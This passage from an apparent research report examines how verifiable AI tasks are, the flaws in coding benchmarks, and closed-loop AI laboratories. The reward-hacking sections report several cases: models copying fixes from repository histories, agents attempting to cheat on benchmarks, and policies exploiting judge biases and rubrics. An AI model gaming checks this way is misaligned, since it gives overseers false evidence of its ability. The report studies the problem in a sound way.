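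Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, has proposed a test that removes the human sources instead. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes his "AlphaZero Test", which asks a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

Pierre Deligne proved in 1974 that when the product is multiplied out, the coefficient of xᵖ lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. His proof used advanced algebraic geometry that mathematicians had spent decades building. A system that proved the bound without that theory would have had to rebuild it or find a way around it. Testing a language model this way would mean training it from scratch on text that leaves out Deligne's proof and everything derived from it. Some of that material could still leak into the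 training text, which is the same risk as for models with a cutoff date.

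## Where answers can be checked automatically and where they cannot

Most of the discoveries that people credit to general-purpose models are in mathematics, where software can check the proofs. The AI researcher Jason Wei connects these two facts in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposes that the easier it is to check the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Others call this the verifier's rule. It depends on the difference between how long a task takes to solve and how long an answer takes to check. A Sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check, while a sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to work out. Anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it does people any good.

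Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Karpathy thinks an AI system can practise a task if it can start again at will, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. In the fuller text reposted by MarketNews, he adds that AI may surpass top experts at such tasks, while it lags at creative and strategic ones.

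Wei's wording makes his law hard to refute, because whenever AI fails at a checkable task, a defender can say the task was not "possible to solve". The law is more useful as a prediction that if two tasks are equally hard for people, AI will master the more checkable one sooner.

### What a verifier needs

Wei lists five conditions for checking solutions: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the results have little noise, and the score is graded. Speed matters because training takes so many attempts. Yue's small training run made about 460,000. Checking them one at a time would take one processor about five days at a second each, or one laboratory about 8,800 years at a week each.

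An automatic checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often over formatting. Test suites for code tend to accept wrong answers instead. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the measured pass rate (pass@k) fell by up to 29%. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also describes.

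Training pushes a model toward whichever wrong answers the verifier accepts, which Wei's list misses by treating errors as noise. A verifier therefore also has to resist exploits and cover what people actually want. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team calls these properties robustness and faithfulness, adds scalability, and thinks most verifiers have only two of the three. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and check more, but a stronger model can fool them. Human experts do well on robustness and faithfulness but cannot grade millions of answers.

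Developers can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key, as they do for competition mathematics. *Rethinking verifiability* separates this case from problems that come with their own check, such as a program with a complete set of tests. A model can practise on solved problems, and the skill may transfer to unsolved ones, but an answer key cannot confirm a discovery because it exists only where somebody already has the answer.

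### Rare answers need a stricter verifier

Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is right, and a verifier accepts every right candidate along with 1 wrong candidate in 1,000. Out of ten million candidates, it accepts all 1,000 right ones and 9,999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted 1 wrong candidate in a million, it would accept about ten wrong ones, and about 99% of the accepted answers would be right.

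In general, let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the probability that the verifier accepts a right one, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 1, the formula gives:

| Right candidates | f = 1 in 10 | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 99% | over 99.99% |
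| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% |

A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the fraction of right answers it accepts and f is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. If right answers become ten times as rare, f must be about ten times lower for accepted answers to be as reliable. False negatives do much less harm. A verifier that rejects half of all right answers doubles the length of the search, but if f is small enough, almost everything it accepts is still right.

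A language model that judged answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. At those rates, if half the answers are correct, 71% of the ones it accepts are correct. If 1 answer in 10,000 is correct, only about 1 in 4,000 of the ones it accepts is correct. More judges help only if they make different mistakes, and in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine frontier models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

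Training tolerates a verifier's errors better than search does, provided the errors are random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) summarise a verifier by J = t − f, the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. They find that a model keeps learning as long as J is above zero, though more slowly as J shrinks. Gupta and Joshi cite a Qwen model that reached 75.9% on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 72.0% when experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% lowered a model's best score on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.878, in a single run at each setting. Random errors do little harm because any particular wrong answer passes only some of the time, so right answers still earn more on average.

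The outcome is different if the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. In the earlier example, the model starts with a 0.0001 probability of giving a right answer and about a 0.001 probability of giving a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The reweighting formula at β = 0.1 multiplies both by about 22,000 relative to rejected answers. The trained model gives a right answer 9% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 87% of the time. The verifier catches nearly all of the model's mistakes before training but misses most of them afterwards.

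### Which fields allow checking

These requirements put fields in a rough order:

| Field | What does the checking | Typical time per check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and formal proof | Exact rules | Seconds, or hours for long proofs | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Code with tests | A test suite | Seconds to minutes | Behaviour that nobody tested |
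| Simulation | A model of the system | Seconds to days | Where the model departs from reality |
| Laboratory assays | A measurement | Hours to weeks | Whether the result holds outside the laboratory |
| Long-run forecasts | The event itself | Years | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| Strategy, philosophy, alignment research | Expert opinion | No agreed end point | Flaws that the experts do not notice |

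Forecasts are easier to check than alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) because events eventually settle them. But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time on questions with even odds from someone who guesses, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 270 independent questions, and few ten-year forecasts are independent of one another.

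Progress has broadly followed this order, with programs surpassing the best players of chess and Go long before language models proved open conjectures. In another post that Willison quotes, Karpathy contrasts ChatGPT's free voice mode, which gets simple questions wrong, with OpenAI's best programming agent, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour. He attributes the agent's progress partly to programming's explicit, checkable rewards.

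The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, and Wei notes that benchmarks tend not to become popular if their answers are hard to check. Nobody has a comparable record of AI progress in philosophy, for example. Mathematics and programming also have enormous archives of worked solutions, so pretraining may explain some of the progress that Wei attributes to verification.

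Models can fail where answers can be checked automatically and do well where they cannot. Lean can check a proposed proof of any formalised conjecture, yet GPT-6 Astra solved only two of Epoch's 68 conjectures in its official run. The rules of Go determine every result, but KataGo still misjudged ring positions. Models have also learned to write clear essays and to predict neuroscience findings better than specialists. Most of that ability came from pretraining, without a verifier.

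### When the tests are wrong

Code ranks high in this order, yet OpenAI abandoned two widely used programming benchmarks in 2026 because of faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, and it passes if its change satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts each. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the bug report. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described in the report.

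About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. If a correct fix could pass them only by luck, a perfect programmer who knew nothing about the tests would score about 84% at most. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. One problem requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that problem mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software, so the test rewarded a fact the model had learned in training.

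OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and so let wrong answers through. The engineers considered these the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such flaws seem to be the hardest to notice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable as written. OpenAI's counts are close to that, at roughly 23% to 25%, when tasks whose main problem is tests that check too little are left out.

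Frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Copying explains part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from looking up the fix in those histories or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copied fixes had supplied about 55 points of the original score, but only 14 points disappeared, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided.

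### Reward hacking

A system is *reward hacking* when it raises its score without doing what the designer wanted, often because cheating takes less work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempts to cheat used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no exploit earned a reward.

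Cheating becomes more common if training rewards it. The Qwen Team trained two programming models on test results and used a monitor to detect shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor's penalties passed 68.8% of the tasks, but 28.6 points of that came from runs with detected shortcuts. The model that lost reward whenever the monitor caught it passed 61.1%, with 0.6 points from such runs. The share of tasks passed without a detected shortcut was therefore 60.5% with penalties and 40.2% without them. The same monitor supplied the penalties and the final count, so these figures miss any shortcut it cannot recognise, although the team kept adding newly discovered tricks to its list during training.

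In most experiments nobody knows the true score, so researchers must infer hacking from a second imperfect judge. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by studying access rules, which are programs that allow or block an action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role, and software can calculate exactly which of them caused it, so the true score is known. The researchers trained a 4-billion-weight model to explain the decisions, using either this score or one of seven flawed versions of it.

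With the exact score, the model's accuracy on new rules rose from 0.731 to 0.871. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to cite about eight features where three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true accuracy fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only the final word, "allow" or "block", which the model was already getting right, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

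Arunkumar and colleagues showed each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. From this they could predict the type of failure before training, but not how large the damage would be.

A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether a model will learn to exploit its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model never learned to use it.

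Designers of automatic checks can close many loopholes in advance. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the verifier rebuilds the program from its source code, runs it under an account that cannot change the score, and gives zero if any test fails to run. It also alters public tests so that memorised outputs do not pass. Such concrete safeguards are rarely possible for open-ended answers.

### Checking open-ended work

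When answers cannot be checked automatically, the usual substitute is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared the training judge with a panel of three frontier models. Under a weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the share of criteria that the judge newly counted as met but the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. Under a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

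The stronger judge did not solve the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors. The panel also consists of models, which may share blind spots, but a rubric can never list everything that might be wrong with an answer.

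In a clinical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The model could bury or omit that advice and make up the lost points by adding advice nobody had asked for. Giving credit only when every criterion in a related group was met recovered a third of the lost quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the rubric reward during training so that fixed templates stop being rewarded.

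Judges also have flaws unrelated to the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment in which researchers plant biases in a judge and see whether the model finds them. In one such experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models exploited six of eight planted biases within 68 to 478 steps. Some judges have flaws that nobody planted, such as approving an answer that consists of a single colon. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong results.

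Learned reward models have a related weakness. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that training moves the policy towards answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers.

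The more promising approaches replace an opinion with a measurement. The Qwen Team's first judges for web pages read the code and looked at screenshots, and models trained with them learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser gave better results without this growth.

Automatic formalisation goes further by using software to translate an answer into Lean and then try to prove it. Gupta and Joshi describe one system that accepted a model's majority answer only if such a proof succeeded. Training on its verdicts worked about as well as training on the answer key (35.40 against 35.56 on an average of nine benchmarks), but 15.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were wrong. If half of the answers were right to begin with, the pipeline was about 5.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one (t/f ≈ 5.5). At that ratio, on problems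 where 1 answer in 10,000 is right, only about 1 in 1,800 accepted answers would be right.

### Can a system surpass its judge?

A system can become better than its verifier at producing answers, as AlphaZero did with a verifier that only applied the rules of the game. Its improvement is limited by how well the verifier can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The ratio t/f measures this. A judge that gives scores can be made stricter by accepting only the highest scores, and Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the reachable accuracy depends on how the judge behaves at that extreme. Small tests cannot measure that behavior. If a judge rejects all of 3,000 wrong answers, the test shows with 95% confidence only that f is below about 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example, that could still leave 91% of accepted discoveries wrong.

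The ratio also worsens as the system improves, because its mistakes become more convincing. In one study from the survey, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The judge's approval could therefore raise the odds that an answer was right by a factor of at most 3.1 for the weak model and 1.2 for the strong one. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve and that developers must keep improving the verifier, which requires a person or measurement that can still catch the errors.

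Experiments with model judges have shown little sign of a system usefully surpassing its judge. Gupta and Joshi found that the trained models rarely exceed 32 billion weights, and the judges are often stronger, so such studies can show at most that a model approaches its judge. In one experiment with more capable judges, the trained model's answers also fooled the supposedly reliable judge used for the final evaluation. A model judge learns its standard of quality mostly from human writing, so training on its verdicts will tend to make a system meet that standard more consistently, which is closer to drawing out existing knowledge than to producing new knowledge.

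One way past the limit is to split a judgement into smaller ones that a judge rarely gets wrong. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a machine-checked list covering factual accuracy, logical consistency and the novelty of the central idea. Another way is to look for flaws in each candidate before accepting it. When Guo and colleagues removed this step from their search system, its average score on six tuning tasks fell from 77 to 36, on a scale that magnifies the differences between versions.

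Both methods assume that somebody knows what to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* disputes this in a reply to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects checking to be much easier than doing. It argues that most products have serious flaws that buyers never notice because they don't know where to look, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. The argument seems strongest for alignment research. A plan for controlling a superhuman system might fail in a way that appears only once the system is superhuman. If sound and flawed plans look the same to a judge, t/f is close to 1, and the judge's approval is almost no evidence that the plan will work.

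## Experiments run by AI systems

An experiment can settle a question that no judge knows how to answer, because its result depends on the thing measured rather than on anyone's opinion. Experiments are also the only way to learn facts that existing text, data and rules don't imply, such as whether an untried compound harms the liver.

Measurements that a laboratory took years ago and never published are as informative as new ones to a model that has not seen them. A simulation, by contrast, can only return what follows from the equations and data its builders put in. A system that experiments on a simulator therefore learns about the world only as far as those equations and data are right.

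### The loop and the choice of experiment

In closed-loop experimentation, a system chooses an experiment, has it run, reads the result and chooses the next one without a human deciding each step. One turn of the loop has five steps:

1. The system lists the hypotheses it considers possible and how likely each one is.
2. It works out what each hypothesis predicts for the available experiments and picks one.
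3. A robot or a person carries out the experiment.
4. Software turns the raw signal, such as an X-ray pattern, into a result.
5. The system raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the result, lowers that of the others, and may add new ones.

The standard rule for choosing is *expected information gain*, the number of bits by which an experiment reduces uncertainty about the hypotheses on average:

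gain = H(hypothesis) − average of H(hypothesis | result),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, so that the uncertainty is one bit. Test A comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the second is. Whatever the result, it leaves one hypothesis at 90% and the other at 10%. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

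so the test yields about 0.53 bits. Test B comes out positive with probability 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other. It leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and so yields only about 0.03.

Repetition can make up for a weak test. Reaching 99% confidence in one hypothesis takes about 3.7 repeats of test A on average, or about 59 of the weaker test B. If A costs $1,000 and B costs $30, B is cheaper, at about $1,800 in total against $3,700. But this holds only if the errors in the 59 repeats are independent, which they would not be if a badly calibrated instrument made the same error every time.

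The rule also depends on the list of hypotheses. It assigns no value to an experiment if every hypothesis on the list predicts the same result, even if the experiment would have shown them all to be wrong. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the system can become very confident in the better of two false ones. A language model can help by proposing more hypotheses, because it learned many possible explanations in pretraining.

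### Adam and the A-Lab

Ross King and colleagues, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, built the first well-known closed-loop system in biology. In 2004 they tested a prototype on yeast genes whose functions they already knew. The experiments it chose cost about a third as much in total as always picking the cheapest one, and about a hundredth as much as picking at random.

Its successor, a robot called Adam, worked on questions without known answers. Biochemists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled the genes for such enzymes in other organisms. It then grew strains that lacked a candidate gene, with and without particular nutrients, and compared their growth. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King and colleagues report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and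 confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence.

People chose the problem and built the model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from. They also repeated the work on one enzyme by hand and confirmed the three genes Adam had proposed for it. A literature search found strong published evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated the enzymes involved as unexplained because its database was incomplete. Similarly, GPT-5 was later credited with solving Erdős problems whose solutions had already been published.

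The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic materials. Good data are much scarcer in this field than in many others (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, 2026). The A-Lab's developers gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested how to make each one, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. When a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days. The first recipes drawn from the literature produced 35 of them, and only six came from recipes chosen after earlier ones failed.

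Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals elements often share positions. They think about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials whose elements share positions in this way. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction to the A-Lab paper.

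The robots had made real powders, but the software that identified them was the weak point. Software that mistakes a known material for a new one causes the same problem as any verifier with false positives. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes adding a step to the loop that limits each claim to what the evidence supports. For a self-driving laboratory, that would usually mean claiming that it made or improved its targets under stated criteria, not that the targets were novel.

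### Language models in the laboratory

Adam and the A-Lab relied on software built for one kind of experiment. Researchers have also used general language models for some of the same steps. One such system, Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, planned and carried out chemical experiments.

In a 2025 preprint, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described Robin, a system that searched for treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease. Its agents read the literature, proposed that helping retinal cells clear away debris might treat the disease, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. It identified ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. On Li's scale, results from systems like this support a candidate under the reported test conditions but do not establish a therapy.

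OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks came closer to a full loop. In February 2026 the companies announced that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, with the aim of making a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell components, without living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by about 40% compared with the best earlier result. People set the goal, handled the reagents and helped improve the protocols. The result covers one protein, so it does not show that the same recipe would work for others.

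| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the experiments | Who did the laboratory work | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Researchers | Adam's software | Robots | Statistics, then researchers by hand |
| A-Lab | Researchers | The A-Lab's software | Robots | X-ray software, later disputed by outside chemists |
| Robin | Researchers | Robin's agents | Researchers | Tests on cells |
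| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Researchers | GPT-5 | Robots, with human help | Measured yield and cost |

GPT-5's best mixture clearly came from measurement, since no text contains the protein yield of an untried mixture. But the model could use what it had learned about protein synthesis in pretraining to decide which of the enormous number of possible mixtures to try.

### Who discovered ART?

The source of Anthropic's first biology result is much harder to identify. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, Anthropic says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that stores short pieces of DNA between regular repeats, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

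*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of them in 21 hours, using about 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme. They narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an odd reverse transcriptase, recognised the resemblance to CRISPR, and searched the literature to see whether anyone had described the system. Anthropic calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

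The enzyme was already known from a large virus that infects bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company says Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the row of repeats and an extra protein beside it. Laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists then showed that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. The system's function is still unknown, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

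Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

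According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre gave CNN two possible explanations. Either information about his work reached the model in training, or the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible and says he cannot show that Anthropic took anything deliberately. Anthropic told reporters that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists cannot see those conversations.

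The two groups may also have found the same pattern independently, since both had the same public databases and the same 2022 data. In that case, Claude found something that existing measurements implied but no one had published, like the materials that Tshitoyan's word model identified from old abstracts.

Some of the knowledge could also have come from the people directing the agents. In a blog post quoted by Scripps News, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. An expert who tells agents to study reverse transcriptases has already chosen a promising place to look. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because the agents had to judge for themselves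 what was interesting in the data.

Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by publishing the prompts and the agents' records, which would show how specifically the agents were directed. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts would rule out a leak through training, but an older model might be too weak to do the search. Whatever these steps showed, if Mestre's account is right, the main features of ART were human knowledge before September 2026, so finding them would not count as superhuman knowledge even if Claude worked them out independently.

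DNA sequences revealed an unusual arrangement in ART, but existing data do not show what the arrangement is for. Finding out will take new experiments.

### How well general agents choose experiments

Single discoveries are weak evidence of how reliable such systems are. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested ten combinations of a language model and an agent program on six research campaigns built from published experiments. An agent starts with a few measured designs and requests further measurements in batches, over three or four rounds. It then submits a program that predicts how well unmeasured designs will perform. To pass, the agent must find enough good designs and rank the unmeasured ones well enough.

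Each combination tried each campaign three times, for a total of 180 trials, of which 51 passed.

| Campaign | Measurements allowed | Candidates | Passes out of 30 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes that cut DNA or RNA | 384 | 20,000 | 8 | Both parts |
| Biosensors | 30 | 677 | 7 | Too few good designs |
| Catalysts for making propylene from CO₂ | 60 | 736 | 6 | Poor predictions |
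| Conditions for the Suzuki reaction, which joins carbon atoms | 192 | 2,764 | 12 | Both parts |
| Catalysts for releasing oxygen from water | 192 | 3,419 | 13 | Poor predictions |
| Magnetic alloys | 64 | 604 | 5 | Both parts |

GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 trials (72%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 (67%). GPT-5.6 Terra came next with 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last, passing none. With only 18 trials, the 95% confidence interval for Astra runs from about 47% to 90%, which is too wide to rank the top two.

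Some agents failed because they stayed too close to designs that had already worked. In the enzyme campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good designs, more than the 190 it needed, but they came from only 142 families, and it needed 175. The magnetic alloys have two separate regions of good designs, and agents never reached the second in nine of the 30 trials.

The campaigns also show how much an agent can get from prior knowledge when it is supposed to be learning from experiments. Published work already points to alloys that are about half cobalt and half nickel, and picking the alloys closest to that mixture, without measuring anything, finds 39 of the 60 best candidates. Wen and Liu therefore score the two regions separately. To succeed in the biosensor campaign, an agent needs 21 of its 30 measurements to be good designs. Successful trials averaged 70% good designs in the first round,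 before the agents had seen any results they had ordered. Unsuccessful trials reached that rate only in the last round, too late to succeed.

None of these agents ran experiments in a real laboratory. In five campaigns they receive measurements that the original researchers recorded, and the propylene campaign uses a model of the catalyst. The data are public, so some of the agents' models may have been trained on them. Wen and Liu plan a version with live experiments, which would rule that out.

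In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) set a harder target, finding the law behind the measurements. A small language model proposes many candidate laws, and a larger one picks a leading candidate, some rivals and the conditions worth exploring. While the evidence is inconclusive, the system runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most. It then refits the candidates to all the data and repeats the fit on random resamples to check whether the same law keeps ranking first. Once one does, the system switches to experiments that estimate the law's parameters more precisely.

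Choosing the experiment on which hypotheses disagree most does not always maximize expected information gain, because a large disagreement can still be smaller than the measurement error. Suppose two hypotheses predict readings of 10 and 20 on an instrument with a typical error of 20, and readings of 1 and 2 on another with a typical error of 0.1. The hypotheses disagree more on the first instrument, but the second provides almost all of the information. Kabra and colleagues could ignore measurement error because their simulators return exact or nearly exact values.

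They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the larger model:

| Test | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method | Same model without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered laws of physics (NewtonBench) | 67.6% | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| Rates of enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Networks of genes that regulate one another | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of problems on which the method found the exact form of the law or network. In physics, PySR, a program that fits formulas to data, matched the numbers on 74.5% of the problems but found the right formula on only 24.1%. GPT-4o-mini on its own tended to give textbook formulas, which are wrong here because the benchmark's designers changed the laws. Pretraining supplied plausible hypotheses, but experiments were needed to find out which were false.

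LLM-AutoSciLab's narrow lead on enzyme reactions is uncertain because it and the runner-up seem to have been tested on different sets of problems. The runner-up was Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments by information gain among a fixed set of models. The percentages fit 57 problems for LLM-AutoSciLab, of which 21 seem to have been hard, but only 38 for Bayesian experimental design, of which three seem to have been hard. On the easy and medium problems, the percentages imply that Bayesian experimental design solved 12 of 35 and LLM-AutoSciLab solved 11 of 36. LLM-AutoSciLab's whole advantage then comes from the hard problems, where it solved 43% and Bayesian experimental design solved none of its three. A method that solved 43% of such problems would still miss all three about 19% of the time.

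### Time, cost, noise and instruments

A computer can score thousands of programs in a day, but experiments with living cells or furnaces take longer. Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, but each one lasted up to five days. A search of 5,000 steps, which AlphaEvolve might complete in one run, would take about 96 years if each step were a week-long experiment that depended on the one before. Laboratories get around this by testing many designs at once, as Ginkgo did. This doesn't increase the number of rounds, though, and a system learns from its results only between rounds.

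AI systems have run few experiments by the standards of machine learning. Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures are about 8% of the 460,000 attempts in Yue's small training run on mathematics problems. Repeating the 180 trials of Autonomous Science Bench in a live laboratory would take about 27,700 measurements. Astra's 18 trials cost $190 in model use, excluding anything a laboratory would charge. To save laboratory time, Wen and Liu propose giving full budgets only to agents that seem likely to pass and spreading the remaining budget where it would best show which agent to trust. They have not yet tested this.

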